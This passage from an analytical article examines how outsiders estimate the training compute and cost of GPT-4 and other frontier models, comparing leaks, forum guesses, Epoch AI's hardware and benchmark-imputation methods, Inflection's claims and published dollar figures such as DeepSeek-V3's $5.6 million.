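The guesses were low because they were not really evidence about the model. Forum users took a figure for compute and ran it through the Chinchilla rule. With 20 tokens per parameter, the usual formula for training compute becomes:

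training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

Dividing the training compute by 120 and taking the square root gives the number of parameters. McAleese's 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP gives 217 billion, and his best guess was about 200 billion, based on tables in the Chinchilla paper. The LessWrong comment's 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP gives 493 billion, and a reply to the comment suggested 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

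Taking the square root also made the size guesses look more consistent than the compute estimates they were based on. The two compute estimates differ by a factor of 5.2, but the sizes differ by a factor of only 2.3.

One commenter's estimates of size and compute were inconsistent. After calculating 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the commenter favoured 200 to 300 billion parameters and 3 to 5 trillion tokens. Training the largest of those models on the most data would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the earlier total. The user who had suggested 500 billion parameters doubted that figure at first, then returned to it because GPT-4's gains in mathematics over PaLM seemed to fit a model that big.

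Knowing GPT-4's exact training compute would not have helped much in estimating its parameters and training tokens. The leaked 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP gives a dense model of 423 billion parameters trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, while the leaked figures are 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The product of parameters and tokens is almost the same in both cases. Training compute determines only this product, so many other pairs would fit equally well.

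Training compute also doesn't indicate the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, because only the active parameters count toward it. An estimate based on the number of chips and days of training doesn't use even the active parameter count, so the LessWrong comment could be within 36% of the leaked compute while the discussion under it was about the wrong kind of model.

The guesses of 200 to 500 billion parameters were decent when compared with only the leaked number of active parameters, within a factor of 1.8. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, and McAleese relied on that remark. It may be true of active parameters: if the leak is right, GPT-4 has 1.6 times as many active parameters as GPT-3 and ten times as many in total.

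A few people did guess the design. The unsigned web essay *GPT4 some technical hypotheses*, mostly written in the first days of March 2023, put "high confidence" on a mixture of experts and on a dataset of around 10 trillion tokens. It also suggested that OpenAI might have trained the model on text alone and added vision afterwards, which matches the later leak. Its reasoning began with OpenAI's business, since a company that sells access to a model needs it to be cheap to run, and using only part of the model on each token saves a lot. Gwern also considered a mixture of experts, but he suggested that OpenAI might have lost time on one that didn't work, which would explain why GPT-4 seemed to him such a small advance for three years' work.

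The essay gave no total for compute, so its success does not extend to that figure. Training on ten trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP with 100 billion active parameters or 3 × 10^25 with 500 billion, and a correct guess that the model was a mixture of experts would not have helped anyone choose between them.

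## Which outside estimates do not themselves rest on leaks?

Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is the most quoted outside estimate for GPT-4. It is within 3% of the leaked figure of 2.15 × 10^25, but both rest on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and schedule, so the match does little to confirm either. A better check needs a different kind of evidence, such as a model's test scores or a comparison by a company that knows the size of its own training run.

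### How Epoch AI got 2.1 × 10^25

Epoch AI based its estimates on hardware, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, openly acknowledged relying on leaks and rumours when he spoke to Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. He said that some information about closed models eventually leaks, and that even unconfirmed rumours can help fill in a rough picture.

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 seems to be older than the account that Patel and Wong published on 10 July 2023. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), a forecasting question that opened on 30 May, set its threshold at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and described this as about 10% of GPT-4. Unless someone edited the title later, the estimate was circulating six weeks before the leak, so Epoch AI can't have worked it out from the leaked details. It could still have used the same rumours, such as the Morgan Stanley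 note's 25,000 chips.

According to a reader's comment under the 2023 LessWrong post *Inflection AI is a major AGI lab*, Epoch AI's calculation assumed 40% utilization. At that rate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.95 million chip-days on A100s, or 78 days on 25,000 chips. The leaked figures are 2.25 to 2.5 million chip-days at 32 to 36% utilization. If the comment is right, the 3% match is partly luck, because Epoch AI assumed fewer chip-days but higher utilization than the leak, and the two differences nearly cancelled out.

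The database has since gained at least one figure that matches the leak. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, cites the database for GPT-4's training time of 90 to 100 days, the same range as in Yam Peleg's thread.

### What depends on the figure

Metaculus used the same estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP when it settled its main question on GPT-4's compute in October 2023. If the true total was 3 × 10^25, a forecaster who knew this would have lost points for predicting it.

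Published cost estimates depend on the same reports. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the chips and energy used up by GPT-4's final run at $40 million, and the cost of buying all the hardware at $800 million. The paper prices an A100 at about $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network gives roughly $30,600 per chip, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 chips. Cottier and colleagues evidently started from a count very close to the reported 25,000, so converting their costs back into FLOP would reproduce the original estimate without testing it.

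The paper also projects costs forward from GPT-4, using a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, $40 million in March 2023 becomes about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If GPT-4's run actually cost twice as much, costs would reach $1 billion nine or ten months earlier. An error in GPT-4's cost would affect the growth rate less, because Cottier and colleagues fitted it to 41 models.

In compute trends, too, the growth rate rests on different evidence from the check on it. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year, based on so many models that one bad entry would barely change the result. It then tests the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold growth gives 1 × 10^25 by GPT-4's release and 4 × 10^25 by the release of Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of December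 2023. Fivefold growth gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. The article compares these projections with Epoch AI's own estimates of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, though it calls the Gemini Ultra figure the "actual" amount of compute.

A trend drawn through only GPT-3 and GPT-4 would be much more sensitive to errors in the GPT-4 estimate. Training compute rose from 3 × 10^23 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2.8 years, or 4.6 times a year. If GPT-4 took half as much compute as Epoch AI thinks, the rate falls to 3.6, and if it took twice as much, it rises to 5.8. GPT-4 matters less to the trend now that larger models have followed it. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, and the largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

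The GPT-4 figure has also become a unit of measurement. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecasts that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030, and describes such a run as exceeding GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. An error in the GPT-4 figure would change these comparisons, but not the 2 × 10^29 forecast, which is based on estimates of supply.

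GPT-4 also affected which other models Epoch AI examined. To find training runs above 10^25 FLOP by lesser-known developers, Epoch looked for models whose test scores matched or beat the lowest score among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It treated all three as known to be above 10^25 FLOP, but only Inflection-2's developer had given a compute figure.

### Inferring compute from test scores

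Benchmark imputation, a method Epoch AI uses, needs no information from inside the company except the model's test scores, which developers usually publish.

1. It collects scores on many tests, such as MMLU and the harder science test GPQA, for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute.
3. It finds the closed model's score on each curve and reads off the compute that corresponds to it.
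4. It takes the median of the results from all the tests.
5. It checks the procedure by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them as if they were closed.

The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is nearly flat at both ends. This suits test scores, because a small model does no better than guessing and a large one can't score above 100%. A common form is:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k × (log compute − m)))

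Here m is the midpoint of the rise, k is its steepness, and the logarithm is to base 10. Solving for compute gives:

log compute = m + (1/k) × ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

The last term makes the estimate unreliable when a score is near the ceiling. An invented four-choice test might have a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at 10^24 FLOP and a steepness of 2. Raising a model's score from 62.5% to 64.5%, near the middle of the curve, raises the compute estimate by 13%, while raising it from 97% to 99% multiplies the estimate by 3.7. Rewording the prompt can easily change a score by two points, so scores on a test that the best models have nearly mastered are a poor guide to how much compute those models took.

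Taking the median limits how much any one test can distort the estimate, for instance if a model saw that test's questions during training. It doesn't correct for anything that raises all the scores together, such as better training data.

### How far off are the results?

Epoch AI reports an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. It gives these examples, to which the last column adds the ratio of the larger number to the smaller:

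| Left out of the fit | Known compute | Estimated compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6, too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1, too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9, too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5, too low |
| All Llama 3 models: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1, too low |
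| All Llama 3 models: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2, too high |
| All Llama 3 models: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2, too high |

These results are respectable for a method that uses no information about how the model was trained. But the estimates depend a good deal on which other models are in the fit. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is 2.6 × 10^25 when the fit includes smaller models from the same family and 4.6 × 10^25 when it doesn't, which is 1.8 times as high for the same scores.

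It is also the only model in the table as large as the closed models that outsiders care about. Most of the models in the test used a fifth of that compute or less, and all of them have published details. Leaving out a Qwen model won't show whether OpenAI or Google trains in some unusual way.

The average error, a factor of 2.2, can change whether a model appears to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI imputes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. If that estimate is too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

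This method, too, uses some inside figures. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large among the models with known compute, but says elsewhere that it calculated this compute from a known training cost and a cloud company's rental price, and rates the result "Low-precision". One or two such models would probably change the fitted curve very little, but they mean that some of the "known" values are estimates.

Imputed values can also make results circular. Anyone who uses them to study how test scores rise with compute will find a neat relationship, because the imputation was based on one. Epoch AI tells users to remove these values first.

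### What if a closed lab is more efficient?

Sevilla told Filan that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models has fallen by about a factor of three a year. A curve relating scores to compute therefore overestimates a new model's compute if it includes older models.

To deal with this, Epoch AI first fits a curve to the Llama 3 models alone. It then keeps only models on or above that curve, meaning those that score at least as well as a Llama 3 model would with the same compute. Epoch thinks the closed models it wants to estimate, such as GPT-4o, were probably more efficient than Llama 3, so they belong with this group rather than with models from 2022.

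The restriction removes models that are clearly too inefficient, but it can't add any as efficient as the best closed lab's. If OpenAI needed only a third of the compute that the models in the fit needed for the same scores, the imputed figure for its model would be three times too high. At Sevilla's rate, that is a one-year lead. A six-month lead would make the figure 1.7 times too high.

The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its known compute, the worst result in the table. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek got unusually good scores from a small training run. Outsiders could see the mistake only because DeepSeek had published the details.

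Imputed figures can also be too low. Epoch AI imputes 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but its notes on Claude Opus 4 describe GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as "next-generation" models of comparable scale. Its figure for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26, seven times higher. If the description is right, the GPT-4.5 figure is probably much too low. Test scores near the ceiling might explain the underestimate, or the extra compute might have improved the model less than the curve predicts.

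Epoch AI has stopped using the method where these problems seem too serious. It gave no imputed figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and better techniques would have made it look larger than it was. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores reflect both their training and the much greater computation they do while answering. Imputation therefore works best for ordinary chat models from about 2024, a small part of what the leading labs have released since.

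GPT-4 is also too old to fall within that range. It finished training in August 2022, nearly two years before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and a curve based on more efficient models could easily make it look several times smaller than it was. The list gives an imputed figure of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 Turbo, the next version. This is close to the leaked total for the original, but OpenAI has not said how it trained the newer model, so the two may have used different amounts of compute. The method is therefore hard to test on GPT-4, the closed model with the most detailed leak.

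### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, combines a hardware estimate with imputation. Google had not given the full details of the run, so, as Sevilla explained to Filan, his colleagues guessed how many of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) the company had used and for how long. Separately, they extrapolated from the test scores of earlier models to estimate what scale would produce Gemini Ultra's scores. The two answers were "kind of similar", which gave them some confidence in a figure of around that size, though Sevilla said it could be off by a factor of five.

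That puts the true value between 1 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26. When both methods are this uncertain, they will usually agree roughly even if neither is accurate. Their agreement is good evidence against an error as large as a factor of 30, but weak evidence for 5 × 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25.

The score-based half may not be fully independent of the GPT-4 reports. Extrapolating to Gemini Ultra required large models for comparison, and few existed at the end of 2023. GPT-4 was an obvious choice, but Sevilla did not say whether his colleagues used it. If they did, an error in GPT-4's compute would have carried over into the Gemini estimate.

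Even so, this estimate is more independent than the one for GPT-4, because neither half needed an account of the run from inside Google. Filan recalled that Daniel Kokotajlo, in a story written around 2021 about the coming years of AI, had given the same figure, exactly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for the largest model of 2024. Kokotajlo had no leak to work from, but his guess matches another estimate, not a measured value.

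### Inflection's comparison with GPT-4

A rival company provided a different kind of check. Inflection AI, a start-up co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, made a chatbot called Pi. On 7 March 2024, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) announced that its new model approached GPT-4's performance with only 40% of the training compute. If C is the compute of Inflection-2.5, then:

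GPT-4's training compute = C / 0.4

The announcement doesn't give C, and the best clue is the previous model. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) says the company trained it on 5,000 H100s, in an 8-bit number format, for about 10^25 FLOP. This figure is plausible because the run would take 58 days at the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved with 16-bit numbers, and using 8-bit numbers could cut that to about a month.

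The result for GPT-4 depends on how Inflection-2.5 compares with that run:

| Assumption about Inflection-2.5 | C | Implied GPT-4 | Compared with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat smaller, still "about 10^25" | 7 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 times lower |
| The same as Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 times higher |
| Inflection-2 plus half as much again | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 times higher |
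| A new run of twice the size | 2.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 times higher |

The "40%" is probably rounded too. If it could mean anything from 35 to 45%, the second row becomes 2.2 to 2.9 × 10^25.

The larger values of C are quite possible. In November 2023, Inflection AI said it looked forward to training even larger models on its full cluster of 22,000 GPUs. At Meta's speed per GPU, that many H100s would finish a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in less than four weeks, and 15 weeks passed between the company's two announcements.

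Epoch AI derived its Inflection-2.5 estimate from its GPT-4 estimate, rather than the reverse. It took 40% of the GPT-4 figure, which gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and then raised the result to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 did better on tests than Inflection-2. This reason is weak, because a company can improve a model without more compute and the unadjusted figure is only 16% lower. With or without the adjustment, the Inflection-2.5 estimate can't support the GPT-4 estimate it was derived from.

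Inflection AI also said that its first model, Inflection-1, used about 4% of GPT-4's compute. That would give a second estimate, but neither announcement includes an operation count for Inflection-1.

### How could Inflection know?

The day after Inflection AI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) remarked in *8th March 2024* that he hadn't been aware that GPT-4's compute was public knowledge. Inflection AI named no source for GPT-4's compute.

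Inflection had possible routes to inside information. Microsoft, which built OpenAI's supercomputer, had led Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round, according to Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"*. Microsoft and Nvidia had also helped build Inflection's cluster. People at either company could have known how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, though passing a customer's secrets to its competitor would have been risky.

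The simpler explanation is that Inflection AI used the published leak, or Epoch AI's figure. Forty percent of the leaked total, 2.15 × 10^25, is 8.6 × 10^24, which a company would round to "about 10^25". If Inflection-2.5 took exactly 10^25, that would be 47% of the leaked total, and the company would more likely have written "less than half". Inflection AI could therefore have calculated the 40% from public numbers if the run was slightly under 10^25, but it could also have used a private figure of 2.5 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

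Inflection made a similar comparison in 2023, when it said that its planned cluster of 22,000 H100s was about three times the compute used to train GPT-4. A reader who quotes the remark under *Inflection AI is a major AGI lab* objected that it confuses a rate, the cluster's speed, with a total, the number of operations in a training run. The remark makes sense only as a comparison between two clusters. *Inflection AI announces USD1.3 billion of funding* quotes the company's figure for the speed of its cluster, 22 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A third of that, which would be the speed of the cluster that trained GPT-4, is 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 23,500 A100s at peak speed.

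This is within 6% of the leaked figure of 25,000 chips, which is close for a loose remark. But the Morgan Stanley note had made that figure public months earlier, and the remark doesn't include how long the chips ran.

Another claim in the LessWrong post fits less well. Inflection expected to be able to train GPT-4 in four months once it had tripled its cluster, which the post puts at about 3,600 H100s before the expansion. At Meta's speed, 10,800 H100s would do 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in four months, about twice the leaked total. Inflection may have expected a lower speed or allowed time for failures. The post instead takes Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 as given and uses Inflection's claim to work out the speed of Inflection's cluster.

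## What does a stated training cost include?

Published costs for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million. The people who calculated them mostly agreed that the training run used about 25,000 A100 chips for about three months, but they differed over what to count as a cost. An outsider needs to know what a figure covers to convert it from dollars to FLOP, and the person who gave the figure often hasn't said.

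### Renting the chips

The simplest method multiplies the GPU-hours of the final run by an hourly rental price. Patel and Wong got their $63 million for GPT-4 this way, assuming about $1 per A100-hour. At that price, $63 million buys slightly more chip time than the 90 to 100 days they report, but the difference is too small to matter much. A price of $1.05 to $1.17 would account for it, as would a utilization of 30%, just under their 32 to 36%.

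The hourly price matters more. Patel and Wong note that $1 an hour assumes someone else will buy the chips, the network and the building and rent them out. Microsoft did this for OpenAI. Patel and Wong also say the $63 million leaves out experiments, failed runs, data gathering, staff, and the later training in which people rate the model's answers. They wrote that the true cost was much higher. The Decoder gave $63 million as GPT-4's training cost without listing these exclusions.

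Cottier and colleagues also calculated rental costs from the prices that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google publish. They normally used the price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested showed that large customers can pay well below the list price. The rental costs were on average about twice the estimates from their preferred method, which gave $40 million for GPT-4. If that ratio held for GPT-4, renting would have cost about $80 million, or $1.40 for each of the 57 million GPU-hours in a 95-day run.

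In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the same research, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) note that a cloud price already includes energy and networking. They think that price overstates the cost for companies that own their chips.

### Owning the chips

The $40 million is an amortized cost, which charges the run only for the value that the hardware lost while the run was using it, plus electricity. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues put the loss at about 28% a year and used this approximation:

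hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years × 0.32

The 0.32 is the annual rate at which the hardware is losing value at the start of the run, which compounds to a 28% loss over a full year. GPT-4 was trained on A100s, which cost about $30,600 each when new, including a share of the server and network. By May 2022, when a 95-day run ending in August would have started, each was worth about $17,500. The run took 6,500 chip-years, so at the 0.32 rate the hardware lost about $36 million in value. That leaves about $4 million of the $40 million for energy, which is close to energy's average share of 9% across the models in the paper.

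This comes to about 70 cents per GPU-hour, half the cloud price, and leaves out interest on loans and the cost of the data centre building. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues expect the true amortized cost to be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million.

Cottier and colleagues could check their method against only two models, both open. The clearer comparison is with OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its training logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million, about a third of the logbook figure. The amortized method may suit a company that owns its hardware, but it can badly underestimate what a company pays when it rents by the hour.

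Counting the full purchase price of the hardware puts GPT-4's training cost at $800 million, 20 times the amortized cost. This figure is useful for estimating how much capital a newcomer would need, but it is far too high for what one three-month run consumed, because the chips were still there afterwards.

### Experiments, failed runs and staff

All the figures so far cover one run or the hardware for it. Before that run, a developer trains smaller versions, tests settings and abandons attempts that go wrong. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times the final run's, with a median of 2.2.

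The evidence for this range is thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 add 14% to the compute of the largest, a minimum because it excludes failures. The developers of OPT-175B estimated their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, smaller models used about 63% of the compute, so the total was about 2.7 times that of the final run. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for GPT-4.

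Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's amortized hardware cost at $90 million, including experiments. To add the cost of research staff, they started with the 284 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. They assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on it and cost $330,000 a year, including shares in the company. Those middle values give about $19 million for each year of development. The share of working time is a very loose guess, with a range of 5 to 80%.

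Across the four models whose total development cost Cottier and colleagues broke down, staff made up 29 to 49% of the total, hardware 47 to 64%, and energy 2 to 6%. Excluding equity, staff made up 19 to 33%. If hardware was 47 to 64% of GPT-4's total, then $90 million of hardware implies a total of $140 to $190 million. The lower part of that range is more likely, because the 49% staff figure is for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues consider it unusually high.

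### Altman's "more than" $100 million

Only one well-known figure for GPT-4's cost comes from a named person inside OpenAI. Sam Altman gave it at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) dates to 13 April 2023. Kundu's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that Altman was asked about speculation that training GPT-4 cost $100 million and said it had cost more than that, without elaborating.

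The $100 million figure was already in circulation, and Altman said only that the cost was "more". He might have given the same answer if the true cost had been $110 million or $400 million. A year later, Fortune (2024) rightly described him as having "vaguely pegged" the cost.

He also didn't say what he was counting. If he meant only rent for the final run, $100 million for the leaked 57 million GPU-hours works out to $1.75 an hour, well above Patel and Wong's price and somewhat above the $1.40 from cloud prices. That is possible, but a broader meaning fits the leak more easily. Multiplying the $63 million by 2.2 to include experiments gives $139 million before any salaries. The remark is therefore compatible with the leak, but also with a run several times larger.

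### Edelman's half a billion

Yafah Edelman, who later advised Cottier and colleagues on their paper, estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars. Edelman wanted to know how much a company has to spend to create such a model, so the estimate includes the full purchase price of the hardware, plus salaries, power and other running costs for up to a year. Hardware was about 80% of the total, staff 18% and power 2%.

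The main evidence was a leaked projection of OpenAI's spending in 2022, with the hardware price as a check. At $15,000 each, 25,000 A100s cost $375 million. Edelman thought GPUs made up about 70% of a cluster's price, which puts the whole cluster at $536 million. Cottier and colleagues' $800 million estimate uses the same price per chip and nearly the same number of chips, but it doubles the chip price to cover servers and networking, while Edelman's estimate adds 43%.

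Edelman justified charging the whole cluster to one model by arguing that the low hourly prices in other estimates require a commitment of several years, which covers most of a chip's useful life. Such a deal is more like buying the chips over time than renting them.

One reader thought the result was far too high because it put spending on computing at about seven times the cost of the final run, which seemed to mean that OpenAI had used 86% of its compute on tests beforehand. The reader would have accepted a factor of two, or perhaps three. If OpenAI used the $375 million of chips for 18 months, with six for testing, three for training and nine for answering users' requests, then only half the price, $188 million, counts toward the cost of creating GPT-4.

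Edelman replied that this was the least certain choice in the estimate, but defended it on the grounds that depreciation is hard to calculate in a fast-changing market. The chips' resale value also depends on whether AI models become profitable, Edelman argued, so a company that buys them risks the whole purchase price. Another reader, who had managed large cloud budgets, added that companies can't sell or reassign every chip on the day training ends, so some sit idle and the real cost is always higher than the purchase price spread over the hours of use.

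The reader was right that GPT-4 did not use up $500 million of hardware. But the factor of seven comes from dividing the price of buying the chips by the price of renting them for three months, so it doesn't show how much compute went to experiments. The ratio would have been about the same if OpenAI had run none.

Later measurements make a factor of seven in compute itself look less strange than it did in 2023. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, so the total was 5.6 times what the final runs used. In their earlier study of simpler models, the total was about twice what the final runs used. They also cite an analysis of three AI companies' financial disclosures in which final runs made up only 10 to 23% of research compute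 spending.

Newer models go through more stages of training, each with its own experiments. Development took over 90% of the GPU-hours Olmo 3 used in the stages after pre-training, compared with 68.5% in pre-training. GPT-4 dates from 2022, when the later stages were usually much smaller, so the better guide is probably the pre-training share, which implies a factor of 3.2, within Cottier and colleagues' range. A research institute training fairly small models may also experiment more, relative to its final runs, than OpenAI did.

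The figures for GPT-4 compare as follows:

| Cost of GPT-4 | Source | How it counts the chips | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | Value lost during the final run | Energy |
| $63 million | Patel and Wong | Rent for the final run at about $1 an hour | Nothing |
| About $80 million | Twice the $40 million, the average ratio | Rent for the final run at cloud prices | Energy, within the rent |
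| More than $100 million | Altman | Not stated | Not stated |
| $140 to $190 million | Calculated from Cottier and colleagues' shares | Value lost during all development | Energy and staff |
| About $500 million | Edelman | Full purchase | Staff, power and other running costs |
| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | Full purchase | Nothing |

Apart from Altman's, these figures all depend to some extent on the same reports of OpenAI's hardware.

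### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much smaller figure for its open model DeepSeek-V3, along with an unusually clear definition. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it multiplied GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, by an assumed rent of $2:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
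| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said its stated training cost for DeepSeek-V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The cost table also has no line for staff, for buying the 2,048 chips, or for making one of the company's R1 reasoning models, which DeepSeek-V3 learned from in its later training.

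If DeepSeek's experiments were as large relative to its final run as Cottier and colleagues' median, the computing for the whole project would have cost about $12 million at the same rental price. With Olmo 3's ratio, it would have cost $31 million. Comparing the $5.6 million with Altman's $100 million therefore exaggerates the difference between the two companies, unless Altman also meant the rental cost of the final run.

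Some published costs are narrower still. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1 in a table of open models, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 512 H800s. Before that, MiniMax had trained an existing model of its own on another 7.5 trillion tokens. Training a model with 46 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $3.4 million at DeepSeek's speed and price. The omitted stage therefore probably cost about six times as much as the reinforcement learning, and neither figure includes the cost of training the existing model.

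Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, doubted that a single dollar figure like DeepSeek's was very informative and reported elapsed time instead. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That period includes evaluations, restarts after crashes and repeated attempts at the later stages, which a count of successful GPU-hours might miss. It doesn't include the research that produced the recipe. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for the whole Olmo 3 family would cost $16.7 million.

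### From dollars to FLOP

To convert a stated cost into training compute, an outsider can proceed as follows:

1. Establish whether the figure is rent, lost value or a purchase price. A purchase price gives only a number of chips, and without a duration it can't be converted any further.
2. Remove staff and anything else that isn't computing. If the figure covers a whole project, staff may be 29 to 49% of it.
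3. If the rest includes experiments and failed runs, divide it by the ratio of total compute to the final run's. For GPT-4's generation this is 1.2 to 4.
4. Divide by the price per GPU-hour.
5. Multiply the GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds, the chip's peak speed and the utilization.

In one line:

training compute ≈ (cost × computing share / development ratio / price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

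DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because its developer published the figures needed to check the estimate. Steps 2 and 3 leave the stated $5.576 million unchanged because it covers only the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 30 to 50%, that cost converts to 3.0 to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting operations from the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is within that range. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. An outsider who knew this and used the 8-bit peak with the usual utilization would have got at least 6 × 10^24, almost twice the correct total.

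The hourly price can cause an error of the same size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. But it predicts a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. Dividing DeepSeek's stated cost by that price would overestimate the GPU-hours by a factor of 1.7.

Altman's remark is harder to convert because step 1 can't be answered for it, or for Dario Amodei's "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranges below treat Altman's $100 million as exact and assume 30 to 50% utilization and A100 prices from $0.70 an hour (the amortized price for GPT-4) to $1.40 an hour (the cloud price).

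| What the $100 million covers | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final run only | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 |
| Possibly experiments and staff too | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 26 |

Not knowing what the stated cost includes makes the range eight times as wide. The leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP is inside the wider range and slightly below the narrower one. The middle of the wider range, 1.6 × 10^25, is within a factor of 1.4 of the leak, but the range extends a factor of five on either side, so the match is weak support. Altman said "more than", so the true upper limit is higher.

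For a newer model, the development ratio could be well above 4, which would lower the bottom of the range. The chip may also be unknown. Patel and Wong calculated that GPT-4's run would have cost $21.5 million on H100s at $2 an hour, a third of their figure for A100s. Their calculation assumes that each H100 works faster than Meta's did in training Llama 3.1 405B. At Meta's speed, the run would cost about $30 million, so a dollar spent on H100s still buys about twice as many operations as a dollar spent on A100s.

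## Does Anthropic's remark on Claude 3.5 Sonnet agree with outside estimates?

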